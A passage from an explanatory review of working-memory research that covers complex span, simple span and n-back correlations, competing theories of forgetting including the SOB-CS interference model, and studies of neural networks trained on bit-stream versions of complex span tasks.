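Only the last figure comes from their analysis. The others can be calculated from the table of correlations and the reliabilities. Correcting for unreliability, as Ackerman and colleagues did, removes random error from each score but not the influence of arithmetic, spatial skill or anything else specific to one test. A factor excludes both the error and these test-specific influences.

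The critics therefore seem right about the two abilities, but Ackerman's lower figure is closer to what a researcher will find with a single test. Latent correlations depend on which tests go into the factor, and a person's latent score can't be measured directly. A school or clinic that gives someone one span test has to rely on the first row of the table, or at best the second.

### Whether complex span needs the sums

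Engle himself came to doubt that complex span predicts reasoning because of its processing task. That explanation implies that simple span should always do worse. In 2007 he and Nash Unsworth reviewed the experiments, reanalysed several of the main data sets, and concluded that simple and complex span largely measure the same processes, such as rehearsing, updating and searching memory, but differ in how much they draw on each one.

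Unsworth and Engle argue that short simple-span lists mostly test rehearsal, because a person can hold three or four words by repeating them. With six or seven words, some will have slipped out of mind by the time of recall, and the person has to search memory for them. The sums in complex span force people to do this even on short lists. When Unsworth and Engle separated the scores by list length, simple span predicted fluid intelligence better as the lists grew longer, and the longest lists predicted it about as well as complex span.

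Older scoring methods hid how well simple span can predict reasoning. In 1999, Engle and colleagues used all-or-nothing scoring on simple lists of up to seven words. This method gives a nearly correct long list the same score as a blank one, so it discards differences between people that turned out to predict reasoning. Partial-credit scoring keeps those differences, which gives simple span a much better chance of predicting reasoning.

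Pascale Engel de Abreu, Conway and Susan Gathercole reported evidence for the other side in *Working memory and fluid intelligence in young children* (2010), which repeated the subtraction with young children. After they controlled for what working memory and short-term memory had in common, the remainder of working memory was still related to fluid intelligence, but the remainder of short-term memory was not. Engle and colleagues had predicted in 1999 that the two kinds of test would overlap more in children, who do not yet rehearse automatically and so need attention control even for a plain list. Because working memory still predicted reasoning separately in this group, the study is fairly good evidence that complex span adds something beyond short-term memory tests.

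This counts against the strongest reading of the 2007 review, that complex span adds nothing once simple span is accounted for. It is compatible with the milder claim that the tests differ in degree, since complex span could then still add something. For a researcher who only wants to predict reasoning in adults, long simple-span lists scored with partial credit may do nearly as well as complex span and take less time. Complex span has the advantage that even its short lists are informative about reasoning.

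### Complex span and n-back

Brain-imaging researchers mostly use n-back to measure working memory, because it gives them exact control over when each item appears. People's n-back scores correlate only weakly with their complex span scores, which is surprising because both tasks require keeping a few items available while more arrive.

In a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 2,178 people, Thomas Redick and Dakota Lindsey (2013) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between complex span and n-back. Simple span's correlation with n-back was 0.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The correlation between complex span and n-back was higher when the complex span test used spatial material (0.31) than when it used words, letters or numbers (0.18). It also depended on who took the tests, and was 0.01 in one sample of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 0.50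 in one of Chicago residents. The low correlation among the MIT students fits Kane's point about samples of very able students.

Single tests could correlate weakly even if the factors behind them correlate strongly, as with fluid intelligence. Florian Schmiedek and colleagues (2009) reported this pattern in 96 people. Their factors for complex span and for tests of *updating*, in which a person keeps replacing old items with new ones, correlated at 0.96. But two of the three complex span tests had loadings below 0.4, while rotation span had a loading of 0.70. The complex span factor was therefore mostly rotation span, which, like one of the n-back tests, used spatial material.

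Burgoyne and colleagues tested far more people and found much less agreement. Correlations between individual complex span and n-back tests ranged from 0.17 to 0.32 and averaged 0.25. The complex span and n-back factors correlated at 0.45, so they shared 20 percent of their variance. Each factor correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than with the other factor, at 0.66 for complex span and 0.74 for n-back. Together they accounted for 68 percent of the variance in fluid intelligence, and each explained some that the other did not.

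One explanation is that n-back asks people to recognise an item, while complex span asks them to produce it. Someone could pass an easy n-back test by noticing that a letter looks familiar. Burgoyne and colleagues made that difficult by including as many *lures* as true matches. A lure is an item that matches an earlier one at the wrong distance, such as a letter that appeared four steps ago when the person is looking for three. People who went by familiarity would have mistaken many lures for matches.

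They prefer another explanation, the disengagement hypothesis. Complex span mostly tests whether people can remember items while doing sums, and n-back mostly tests whether they can drop items that no longer matter. Solving a new problem takes both abilities, because people have to remember a promising idea and drop it if it fails. The hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers acknowledge that other theories do too, including one in which working memory is the ability to build and change links between items.

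Some of the gap may also come from the design. The researchers used only two n-back tests, which had identical timing, keys and numbers of lures and correlated with each other at 0.71, so the n-back factor probably includes a good deal that is specific to this format. When they added two other updating tests to the n-back group, and a test in which people reorder letters and numbers to the complex span group, the correlation between the two factors rose from 0.45 to 0.57. They describe the separation as stronger in this broader analysis, but a higher correlation means the factors were less separate. Even so, 0.57 is well below 1, and unreliable scores are not the main reason, since correcting the 0.32 correlation between symmetry span and letter n-back for unreliability raises it only to 0.38.

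A brain-imaging study that measures working-memory capacity with n-back ranks people quite differently from a reading study that uses operation span. With a correlation of 0.25, someone in the upper half on one test has only a 58 percent chance of being in the upper half on the other. Readers therefore need to know which test each study used before comparing their findings, and Burgoyne and colleagues advise researchers not to treat the tests as interchangeable.

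### What the correlations leave out

All these results concern differences between people, and Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle base the idea of working-memory capacity on such differences. If everyone in a study recalled five more items, each correlation would stay the same, so a correlation doesn't show how much anyone can remember.

A score therefore means little without other people's scores. Someone who recalls 33 of the 42 squares in symmetry span would be somewhat above average in the sample of Burgoyne and colleagues, where the mean was about 29 and the standard deviation 8. With a reliability of 0.74, the typical error in one person's score is about 4 squares, so a second session could easily put them at the average. They have about a 60 percent chance of also being above average on the four fluid intelligence tests combined. In a sample with a higher mean, the same 33 squares could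 be a poor score. These correlations come only from people, so they are no evidence about how the scores of different language models would relate to one another.

A correlation between people's scores on two tests does not show that improving one score would improve the other. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight does not make an adult taller. In several of the training studies that Redick and Lindsey reviewed, people who practised n-back for weeks got better at other versions of n-back, but in most of these studies they did not get better at complex span.

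## Why an interleaved task lowers recall

People recall fewer letters when they have to check a sum before each one. Psychologists have four main explanations. While calculating, the person may lose track of the goal of remembering the letters, or may have to search longer-term memory for them afterwards. The letters may also fade with time, or get mixed up with the material in the sums.

The reason recall falls affects which parts of the test matter. If letters fade from memory, timing is essential, and an untimed version measures something else. If they get mixed up with other material, the content of the processing task matters more than its timing.

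### Keeping to the goal

Randall Engle, Michael Kane and their collaborators explain complex span scores mainly by attention control. In operation span, each arithmetic problem draws attention away from the letters. People with good attention control return to the letters as soon as they finish the problem, without being distracted by unrelated thoughts.

If this is right, people with high spans should also do well on tests that need control but hardly any memory. Burgoyne and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, the antisaccade task, a cue flashes on one side of the screen and the person has to look at the opposite side. They can't ignore the flash, because it tells them which way to look. Kane and colleagues gave this task to 203 people in 2001. Those with higher working-memory capacity looked at the flash by mistake less often, and recovered faster when they did.

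The other test plays a different stream of speech into each ear. People repeat one stream aloud and ignore the other, which includes their own name. About a third of people notice it. Conway and colleagues (2001) found that people with low capacity noticed their name more often than people with high capacity, presumably because they were worse at shutting out the other stream.

The 1999 study by Engle and colleagues inferred attention control by subtraction, but Engle's group later measured it directly. In Draheim and colleagues' 2021 analysis, working-memory capacity predicted attention control with a coefficient of 0.75, and attention control predicted fluid intelligence with a coefficient of 0.65. The direct path from capacity to fluid intelligence was 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that attention control can fully explain the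 link. The coefficients support a somewhat weaker claim. The path through attention control accounts for 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.49 of a total effect of 0.70, or about 70%, and the remaining direct effect could be real.

This evidence comes from comparing people with one another, so it doesn't show how much an extra sum or an extra second should lower the number of letters recalled.

### Searching for what has slipped out of mind

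Nash Unsworth and Engle add a second stage to this account, in which people search longer-term memory for items that the sums have pushed out of mind. The cues they use are ones such as "the list I have just seen", and a vague cue also brings back letters from earlier lists. People therefore differ in how much they can keep in mind and in how well they narrow the search.

David McCabe (2008) found evidence for the search stage by testing people twice on the same words. Immediately after each list, people recalled more words from simple span lists than from complex span lists. On a later test, they recalled more words from the complex span lists. McCabe proposed that people practice retrieving earlier words in the gaps between processing steps. Repeating a short list under one's breath gives much less of that practice.

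This account also explains why earlier lists can lower recall. Operation span reuses the same few letters, so a person searching memory for the current list has to reject letters that were correct on recent lists.

### Sharing time between letters and sums

Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos based their *time-based resource-sharing* theory on two assumptions. First, items in working memory fade within seconds unless the person thinks back to them, which they call refreshing. Second, people have a single general focus of attention that can serve only one task at a time. The letters therefore fade while a sum occupies the person's attention, and the person refreshes them as soon as the sum leaves even a short gap.

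What matters is therefore the share of time that the sums take up, which Barrouillet and Camos call cognitive load:

$$CL = \frac{aN}{T}$$

Here $a$ is how long each operation occupies the focus, $N$ is the number of operations between two items, and $T$ is the total time between them. Barrouillet and colleagues tested the formula in 2007 with people who remembered consonants and made 4, 6 or 8 simple judgements in the 6.4 seconds after each one. If each judgement occupies the focus for half a second, 4 judgements give a load of 0.5 × 4 / 6.4 = 0.31 and leave about 4.4 seconds for refreshing. With 8 judgements, the load is 0.5 × 8 / 6.4 = 0.63 and about 2.4 seconds are left.

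Span fell as the pace rose. It was also lower when people judged whether a number was odd or even than when they judged where something was on the screen, which took less time. Across many experiments, span falls roughly in a straight line as load increases, so going from 4 to 6 judgements should lower span about as much as going from 6 to 8. The pattern holds in both children and adults, and for many kinds of material. Ricker and Vergauwe (2022), in *Boundary conditions for observing cognitive load effects in visual working memory*, note that other researchers have replicated the effect many times and called it a law of cognition, though Ricker and Vergauwe themselves study its limits when people remember visual material.

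Under the formula, eight judgements in 8 seconds give the same load as four in 4 seconds, so they should not lower recall any further, even though the person has to hold the letter for twice as long. Barrouillet and colleagues reported this result in 2004.

### Sums that leave traces in memory

Klaus Oberauer, Stephan Lewandowsky and their colleagues think recall can drop without any fading of memories, because people cannot help storing some of the material they process, and it interferes with the items they are trying to remember. They built this idea into a small neural network called SOB-CS ("serial order in a box, complex span") in *Modeling working memory* (2012). They call the words or sums in the processing task distractors, but these are interruptions in the sense used here, because people have to respond to them.

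The network has a layer of 16 units for positions in the list and a layer of 150 units for content. Each letter, digit or word is a pattern of +1s and −1s across the content layer. Each position is a pattern across the position layer, and neighbouring positions have similar patterns. A table of connection weights, W, links the two layers and holds the whole list at once.

**Encoding.** When a letter arrives, the network links its pattern $v$ to the pattern $p$ of the next free position by changing the weights:

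$$\Delta W = \eta\, v\, p^{T}, \qquad \eta = A\,(1 - e^{-6t})$$

The strength $\eta$ grows with the time $t$, in seconds, that the person spends on the letter. It approaches its maximum $A$ exponentially at a rate of 6 per second, so it reaches 95 percent of $A$ after half a second. Oberauer and colleagues took this rate from experiments on how fast people store single letters. $A$ is larger when the letter differs more from what the network would predict at that position from its current weights.

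**Damage.** When the person processes a word or a sum, the network stores it by the same rule, and links it to the position of the letter just before it. That position now holds a mixture. Take a toy version with four content units in which F is (1, 1, −1, 1), and suppose the network stores an intervening word half as strongly as the letter. If the word's pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), the position holds

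$$(1, 1, -1, 1) + 0.5 \times (1, 1, -1, -1) = (1.5,\; 1.5,\; -1.5,\; 0.5)$$

A less similar word, (−1, 1, 1, −1), gives (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5). The first mixture has a similarity of 0.94 to F and the second 0.87, where 1 means the patterns differ at most in strength.

**Removal.** In any free time after a processing step, the network subtracts the link it has just made. Removal is slower than encoding. After $t_f$ seconds of free time, it reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-1.5 t_f}$ of its maximum, or 95 percent after two seconds. This rate comes from experiments in which people learned that they could drop part of what they were remembering, and the dropped part kept slowing their responses for one to two seconds.

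At recall, the network activates each position in turn and retrieves a distorted pattern. It compares this pattern with every possible letter and picks one, usually the closest. Because neighbouring positions have similar patterns, the network also retrieves part of the neighbouring letters' patterns, which is why people often swap adjacent letters. The network then removes the letter it reported so that it is not repeated.

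The model also produces the effect of pace. The table uses the judgements from the earlier example, with half a second for each:

| Judgements in 6.4 seconds | Cognitive load | Free time after each | Removal, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.1 seconds | 81% |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.57 seconds | 57% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.3 seconds | 36% |

At a fast pace, a person has less time both to refresh the letters and to remove the judgements from memory. Simulated spans in SOB-CS, an interference model, fall almost linearly as load increases, as people's do. The load effect alone therefore can't distinguish fading from interference, although it was the main evidence for fading.

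### Longer sums or shorter pauses

With the number of operations fixed, an experimenter can raise the load by making each operation longer or the pauses shorter. If letters fade from memory, both changes should lower recall considerably. In SOB-CS, mainly shortening the pauses lowers recall, because lengthening an operation beyond half a second barely strengthens the unwanted trace.

Early experiments could not separate the effect of a longer judgement from that of a shorter pause, because in a fixed time slot a harder judgement leaves less time afterwards. Oberauer and Reinhold Kliegl raised this problem in 2006. Portrat, Barrouillet and Camos replied in *Time-Related Decay or Interference-Based Forgetting in Working Memory?*, where they varied the length of the operation, held the pause constant, and reported that longer operations still lowered recall, which favours fading. Lewandowsky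 and Oberauer objected in 2009 that harder judgements produced more mistakes, and that people had kept thinking about those mistakes during the pauses. When they allowed for this, the evidence for fading disappeared. In 2011, Barrouillet and his co-authors maintained that experiments with controlled timing point to fading, but conceded that then-recent work on plain short-term memory had favoured interference.

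Oberauer and colleagues ran three more experiments with the same method. People remembered letters or words. Between these items, they decided whether a word named something larger or smaller than a soccer ball. Things close to that size take longer to judge. After each key press, the program added a short or a long pause.

Longer pauses clearly improved recall in all three experiments. Harder judgements lowered recall by an average of only 2.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 3.8). SOB-CS had predicted a loss of 1.0 points. TBRS*, a computer version of Barrouillet and Camos's theory from Oberauer and Lewandowsky's *Modeling working memory* (2010), had predicted a loss of 8.6 points.

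That is good evidence against rapid fading, with two reservations. First, the researchers had to assume how much of each response time was spent seeing the word and pressing the key, when the focus was free. They used half a second, then tried values from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and SOB-CS still fitted better. Second, critics of the theory wrote the program used to represent it. Oberauer and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if the theory is right, at least one working program should reproduce the data, so its supporters should now produce one. The measured loss was also more than twice what SOB-CS predicted, which leaves some room for slow fading.

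### April, April, April

Interference depends on what people process as well as when. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2010) tested this by having people read words aloud as fast as they could after each letter in a list of five. They might read one word, the same word four times ("April, April, April, April"), or three different words ("April, May, June"). Reading four identical words took about as long as reading three different ones, so if letters were forgotten only because they fade with time, both should lower recall equally.

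One word lowered recall well below that of a plain list. Repeating that word three more times did little further harm, but three different words caused a substantial further loss. In SOB-CS this happens because the network stores new material more strongly than familiar material. The second "April" matches what the network already predicts at that position, so it adds almost nothing to the mixture.

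A supporter of time-based sharing can answer that repeating a word hardly occupies attention, so the load was lower. With that assumption, TBRS* reproduced the average scores but not the pattern across list positions. The simulation refreshes the list from the start in every gap, so the words hardly affect recall of the first letter and mainly lower recall of later ones. In the experiment, the words lowered recall by similar amounts throughout the list. Oberauer and Lewandowsky also tried refreshing letters in random order, or only the latest one, but then the simulation lost the advantage that early letters have over middle ones in people's recall. Some untested order may still work.

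People also made different kinds of mistakes. With a plain list, they mostly reported the right letters in the wrong order. When three different words followed each letter, they more often left a letter out or reported one that had not been on the list, especially towards the end of the list. SOB-CS produces the same pattern because, in the model, an intervening word distorts a letter without making it more like the other letters.

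### When similar words help

In the toy example, the similar word did less damage, which is an odd prediction because similar things are usually easier to confuse. In *Interference between maintenance and processing in working memory*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues tested it in four experiments. People remembered four made-up words and read two other made-up words aloud after each one. The two words sounded like the item just before them in one condition and like the next item in another. In the control condition, they resembled none of the items.

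Recall was better when the words people read aloud resembled the item just before them, but not when they resembled the next one. SOB-CS predicts this because the network links each word to the position of the preceding item. Fading would not easily explain it, because the timing was the same. When people wrongly reported a word they had read aloud, it usually replaced the item just before it, and did so more often when the two sounded alike. Similar words were therefore confused with the items more often, but they also distorted the items less, which helped recall more than the confusion hurt it.

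Recall is also worse when the items and the processing task use the same kind of material, such as words with sentences. Turner and Engle found this in 1989 by having people remember words or digits while they read sentences or checked equations, and Conlin and colleagues repeated the result in 2005. Oberauer and colleagues explain it by how people choose an answer. Someone who knows that all the items were words will never report a digit, however blurred the memory, but if they read sentences between the items, every word they have just read is a possible answer. In a simulation, recall was 52 percent correct for words with digits in between and 46 percent for words with other words in between.

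### Words against places

If a single focus of attention handles both storage and processing, a spatial task should lower recall as much as a verbal task that occupies attention for the same time. In *Domain-specific interference between storage and processing in complex span*, Thalmann and Oberauer separated two parts of the processing task, working out the answer and giving it. People remembered either six words or the positions of four dots. Between these items they saw pairs of letters and judged either whether the letters' names rhymed or whether their shapes were symmetrical. They answered by speaking or by pointing. The researchers held the cognitive load constant, so any difference in recall had to come from the kind of work.

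The type of judgment and the way people answered affected recall separately. People remembered the dots less well after judging symmetry than after judging rhymes, and less well after pointing than after speaking. For words the pattern was reversed, and judging rhymes and speaking lowered recall more. Pointing to an answer is therefore part of the processing task, even though the person has already made the judgment.

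This result is evidence that load isn't the only cause, but load could still be one of them. In *Visual and Spatial Working Memory Are Not That Dissociated After All*, Vergauwe, Barrouillet and Camos paired visual and spatial memory tasks with visual and spatial processing tasks, and varied the load in each combination. They argue that, after accounting for load, time-sharing between processing and memory explains much of the apparent separation between visual and spatial memory. In another study by Vergauwe and colleagues (2010), verbal processing lowered spatial memory, and spatial processing lowered verbal memory, in proportion to load. Verbal processing hurt verbal memory more than spatial processing did, but the two hurt spatial memory about equally.

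SOB-CS accounts for these mixed results by giving verbal and spatial material separate sets of content units. In the model, a spatial task that uses none of the verbal units does not harm memory for words, at any pace. In simulations with an overlap of between 5 and 50 percent, the harm grew with the overlap, and with enough overlap, span again fell as load rose. However, nobody can measure the overlap. A person may describe a dot to themselves as "middle left", tell themselves which key means "yes", or move their eyes while reading a sentence, and each of these mixes the two kinds of material. Oberauer and colleagues admit that this makes their strict prediction of no interference without overlap very hard to test. A researcher can fit almost any amount of cross-domain interference by choosing the overlap after seeing the results, so these results support the model less than the experiments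 with similar words do.

The removal step may connect this model to attention control. In the data of Kane and colleagues, verbal and spatial factors correlated at 0.83 for complex span and 0.63 for simple span. Oberauer and colleagues simulated 2,000 people who differed in how fast they removed unwanted material and, separately for words and for places, in how well they told items apart. The simulated scores reproduced the closer link for complex span, since fast removal helps with both kinds of material and matters most when there is something to remove after every item. The simulation assumed that each person had a single removal rate for all the tests, so it shows that this explanation could work. Oberauer and colleagues say that differences in other parts of the model might also explain the pattern.

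Some independent evidence suggests that removal differs between people and takes effort. Carretti and colleagues (2004) had people listen to short lists of words, remember the last word of each, and tap the table whenever they heard an animal. At recall, people with low capacity were especially likely to report animals they should have dropped. Fawcett and Taylor (2008) found that people reacted more slowly to a signal on the screen just after being told to forget an item than after being told to remember it. If dropping something takes effort, a person with poor attention control may be slower at it.

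SOB-CS cannot explain why earlier lists impair recall, because the network starts afresh on every trial. It also leaves out rehearsal, though about a third of people say that they mainly repeat the items to themselves. Oberauer and colleagues reply that these people do barely better than those who report just reading the items. People who make up images or sentences from the words do better, which neither fading nor removal directly explains.

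### Time pressure, competing content and a goal to hold

Because each account gives a different cause for the loss, each also implies different requirements for a valid test.

In Engle and Kane's account, the test must make a person keep a goal in mind while another task competes for control. The materials can be words, squares or arrows, as long as the person has to do both tasks. A reminder to remember the letters before every sum would presumably make the test easier by reducing the need to keep the goal in mind. Unsworth and Engle's version adds that some letters must have slipped out of mind before recall begins, so that the person has to search memory for them. Reusing the same few letters improves the test because it makes this search harder.

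Barrouillet and Camos's measure of load requires the experimenter to control the timing of the task. The load can't be calculated unless $a$, $N$ and $T$ are known, and in a self-paced test people can refresh the letters whenever they need to. Making the sums harder doesn't prevent this, because people can take longer over them and then pause.

Oberauer and colleagues argue that intervening material must change from one step to the next and share features with the items to interfere strongly with recall. Repeating "April" therefore interferes little, even if it fills the same number of seconds as a more varied task. In their account, time matters mainly because people can use free time to remove the intervening material from memory. Interference does not depend on elapsed time, so it could also lower recall in a transformer that still has every letter in its context window.

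The automated operation span at least partly meets all these requirements. It has a time limit set for each person, a new sum before each letter and two tasks to keep up, so an ordinary score doesn't show which of them lowered recall. Removing the time limit would leave the goal and the competing numbers in place, but a researcher who explains the test by cognitive load could no longer say what the score measured.

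## Training neural networks on complex span tasks

A person who takes an operation span test already knows how to add and what it means to remember a list, and needs only a few practice trials. A neural network that starts with random weights has to learn all of this from examples, including which items to keep, what to do with the rest and when to answer. Its accuracy depends on both how well it has learned the task and how much it can hold, so a single accuracy figure can't separate the two.

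### Lists of 8-bit items

Jayram and colleagues at IBM Research began this work in 2018 by rewriting complex span tests as streams of bits. Each item is a string of eight bits, such as 10110010, so the network has no pictures, words or numbers to interpret. A marker before each short run of items indicates what the network should do with the run, such as store or transform it. The network has to learn what the markers mean in training, from the outputs that count as correct. Blank items in the stream give it time to respond.

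In this Operation Span task, items to remember alternate with items to rotate. Rotating an item means swapping its first four bits with its last four, so 10110010 becomes 00101011. The table shows one short trial step by step, without the markers.

| Step | The network reads | The network has to output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01100001, to remember | |
| 2 | 10110010, to rotate | |
| 3 | blank | 00101011 |
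| 4 | 11010100, to remember | |
| 5 | 01011110, to rotate | |
| 6 | blank | 11100101 |
| 7 | blank | 01100001 |
| 8 | blank | 11010100 |

The rotated items serve the same purpose as the sums in the human test, since the network has to process each one and answer before the list continues. Rotation is much simpler than arithmetic because it rearranges the bits of every item in the same way. But in training a run can contain up to six items, and the network answers only after reading the whole run, so it has to remember those items as well as the list.

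The other four complex tasks differ in what happens to the items in between. In the table below, each letter is one 8-bit item, and capital letters are list items.

| Task | The network reads | The network has to output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Span | A B, p q, C D, r s | p q rotated, straight after reading them; r s likewise; at the end A B C D |
| Forget | A B, p q, C D, r s | p q unchanged, straight after reading them; r s likewise; at the end A B C D |
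| Ignore | A B, p q, C D, r s | At the end A B C D |
| Scratch Pad | A B, C D, E F | At the end E F only |
| Reading Span | A B C, D E F | At the end C F |

Ignore contains distractions, while Operation Span and Forget contain interruptions. Reading Span has little in common with the human test of the same name, and it is not a complex span test because it has no processing task. Its "sentences" are runs of meaningless bits, which the network does not judge. The network only has to remember the last item of each run, and the rest is filler. It can identify the last item only when the next marker arrives.

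### One position and two bookmarks

Jayram and colleagues designed their network, Differentiable Working Memory, to access its memory in sequence, as they believe people do. It reads and writes at a single position in the memory, so it can't read from one slot while writing to another. Its controller has only five units, fewer than the bits in an item, which prevents it from storing a copy of an item outside the memory.

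The weights $w$ that mark the position add up to 1. Of the network's two bookmarks, $B^1$ and $B^2$, one always marks the starting slot, and the network can move the other. At each step, the controller mixes the current position with the bookmarks:

$$w' = \delta^0\, w_{t-1} + \delta^1 B^1_{t-1} + \delta^2 B^2_{t-1}$$

The three $\delta$ values also add up to 1. The network can then shift the result by one slot in either direction. If it is at slot 5 of 5 and its movable bookmark marks slot 3, setting $\delta^2 = 1$ moves its position to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A forward shift of one slot then gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). With $\delta^0 = 1$, the network is still at slot 5 when the shift is applied.

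These moves are enough for Operation Span. The network can write the first run of the list, bookmark the next free slot, and write the items to be rotated starting there. It then jumps back to the bookmark, reads those items out in rotated form, and jumps back again so that the next run of the list overwrites them. At the end, it jumps to the starting slot and reads the list in order.

### Accuracy at 100 and 1,000 items

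In training, the complex tasks had one to three runs of one to six items. Jayram and colleagues then tested the networks on five runs of 20 items and on 50 runs of 20 items. They compared their network with an LSTM and with the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), a network with a separate memory that Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2016. All three networks got perfect scores on Operation Span at the training lengths.

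| Operation Span | Trainable weights | Accuracy, 100 items | Accuracy, 1,000 items | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable Working Memory | 1,066 | 99.95% | 99.64% | 3 of 10 |
| DNC | 4,792 | 79.22% | 53.61% | 0 of 10 |
| LSTM | 5,279,752 | 58.16% | 51.26% | 0 of 10 |

These figures are percentages of bits recalled correctly, and a network that guesses gets half of the bits right, so the DNC and the LSTM were close to chance on the longest test. Psychologists count an item only if the whole item is right, and the two scores can differ considerably. If a network either recalls an item perfectly or loses it and guesses all eight bits, an accuracy of 99.64 percent means that it lost about 0.7 percent of the items. If the wrong bits were scattered at random instead, about 3 percent of the items would contain a mistake. The difference is small for Operation Span but not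 for the Ignore task, where the same network's accuracy at 1,000 items was 90.05 percent. It would have recalled 80 percent of the items correctly under the first assumption and 43 percent under the second.

The required output in Operation Span includes the rotated items, so the accuracy figure, unlike the human score, probably also combines performance on the processing task with recall.

A training run converged if the network's error on the 100-item test fell below a strict threshold. Only three of the ten runs on Operation Span converged, the fewest for any of the eight tasks that Jayram and colleagues used. Forget converged in five runs and Ignore in eight. Forget and Operation Span were also the only tasks on which their network needed more than 10,000 batches of 16 sequences. Having to answer in the middle of the list apparently made a task harder to learn, which resembles the greater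 harm that interruptions usually do to people. But with only ten runs per task, a gap as large as three against eight would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time even if the two tasks were equally hard to learn.

The true success rate for Operation Span could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The published accuracy of 99.64 percent is an average over runs, and it could hardly be that high if it included seven bad failures. Either the average leaves those runs out or they missed the threshold narrowly. Later work has sometimes used many more runs. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) reports on 50 separately trained transformers for each value of n in n-back.

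### Overwriting and skipping

Jayram and colleagues also looked at how their network used its slots. In Scratch Pad, where only the last run matters, it could store all the runs one after another and bookmark the last. To their surprise, it always returned to the start and wrote each new run over the previous one, even when it had plenty of free slots. They suggest this was simpler to learn, because the network could respond to every marker by jumping to the same bookmark.

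The networks used two strategies in the Ignore task. For example, in the stream A B, p q, C D, r s, the network has to recall only the capital letters. With the "overwrite" strategy, it writes p and q in slots 3 and 4, then jumps back to slot 3 and replaces them with C and D. It then writes r and s in slots 5 and 6, so it needs six slots. With the "skip" strategy, it stays at one slot while p and q go by and moves on only for letters it has to recall, so it needs four or five slots.

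Skipping saves space but is harder to learn. When overwriting, the network moves forward one slot at every step except at a marker. When skipping, it has to remember whether it is in a run to store or a run to ignore, and it can hold that information only in its five-unit controller. In one training run, the network was overwriting at episode 1,757 and had switched to skipping by episode 17,685.

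Overwriting resembles the removal step in SOB-CS, the interference model of human working memory by Oberauer and colleagues. Skipping resembles the idea that people keep the intervening material out of memory, and Jayram and colleagues cite evidence that people with high capacity store fewer irrelevant items. Other researchers describe such filtering as a gate. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) compares the gates that neuroscientists describe in the brain with what transformers learn from a test designed for people. In the test, they store a letter or a number only when told to update it.

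The parallel is limited, because the network keeps items in separate slots, so one item doesn't blur another. Once the network has overwritten p with C, nothing of p needs to remain. In SOB-CS, whatever a person fails to remove distorts their memory of the list.

### A memory as long as the list

For each batch of trials, Jayram and colleagues gave the two networks with a separate memory as many slots as the input had items. Differentiable Working Memory, trained on lists of at most 18 items, made almost no errors on lists of 1,000. That is good evidence of learned control and of generalisation to longer input. It doesn't measure capacity, because the researchers always gave the network enough slots.

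The DNC's failure is informative for the same reason. It had room for the whole list, so what it learned from short lists must not have carried over to long ones. The LSTM's failure is harder to interpret. Its state has a fixed size (three layers of 512 units), while 1,000 items contain 8,000 bits, so the LSTM may have run out of room, failed to learn a general rule, or both.

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, explain why some networks can apply a rule to longer lists than they were trained on and others cannot. A network can repeat a list backwards by storing each symbol under its position and looking up the positions in reverse. If it learned this from lists of up to 40 symbols, its training does not determine what it should do at position 41. A network can instead move a counter up by one for each symbol it receives and down by one for each symbol it repeats,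 each time recalling the symbol that came in when the counter last had its current value. This method depends only on whether two counter values are the same, so a longer list presents no new kind of situation.

In their experiments, a transformer reversed 40 symbols without error but performed at chance by 50. They trained their own machine, built on the counter principle, on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged its memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. Differentiable Working Memory seems to fit this account, since its controller receives the content of the current slot but never the slot's number.

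He and Wu also work out what happens when the memory is too small for the list, which Jayram and colleagues' accuracy scores do not cover. If a machine that has learned to reverse random bits can tell apart only $L$ moments, its accuracy on a list of length $n > L$ is

$$\frac{L + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - L)}{n}$$

A network that can store only the first $L$ items gets those answers right and guesses the rest. With $L = 100$, its accuracy is 100 percent for a list of 100, 75 percent for 200 and 55 percent for 1,000. A curve that starts to fall in this way at the known memory size shows a real limit on capacity. A score of 55 percent at a single length could also come from a network with ample memory and a poor rule. Jayram and colleagues shrank their network's memory in some experiments to study its strategies, but did not plot accuracy against memory size.

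### Using one memory for several tasks

People who do well on one span test tend to do well on others. *Using Multi-task and Transfer Learning to Solve Working Memory Tasks* (2018), a companion study from the same IBM group, shows that this need not hold for a network. Jayram, Kornuta and colleagues split their network into an encoder, which writes the list into memory, and a solver, which reads it and produces the answer. They trained both parts to repeat lists of 3 to 20 items, froze the encoder, and attached new solvers for other tasks.

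The frozen encoder worked for reporting every other item and for checking whether a second list matched the first, but the network did no better than guessing when trained on backward recall. To find out why, the researchers fed the encoder one item repeatedly. The slots should have had the same content but differed slightly, because what the encoder wrote for each item depended on the items before it. A solver that works forwards has presumably already recovered those earlier items and can allow for them, while one that starts at the end cannot.

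Training the encoder on forward and backward recall together solved the problem. With this encoder frozen, new solvers learned each of the five tasks in 6,900 to 11,000 steps and scored perfectly on lists of 1,000 items, again with the memory enlarged to fit. A network's perfect score on forward recall therefore does not show that it has stored the list in a form that other tasks can use. This makes a battery of tests as useful for networks as for people, though for a different reason.

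The study also shows that learning depends heavily on the moves the designers provide. A solver has to advance two slots at a time to report every other item. One that could shift by only one slot never learned the task, while one that could shift by two learned it in 7,200 steps. Differentiable Working Memory has bookmarks, which suit a task that keeps returning to an interrupted list. The Neural Turing Machine, an earlier and similar network by Graves and colleagues, solved four of the five tasks in the companion study at 1,000 items, though more slowly. Jayram and colleagues did not include it as a comparison for Operation Span, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from the bookmarks.

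None of the transfer results concern complex span. In the companion study, Jayram and colleagues left out tasks with interruptions because they expected them to need new ideas. The encoder would have to stop in the middle of the list, do something else and find its place again.

### Complex span in pictures

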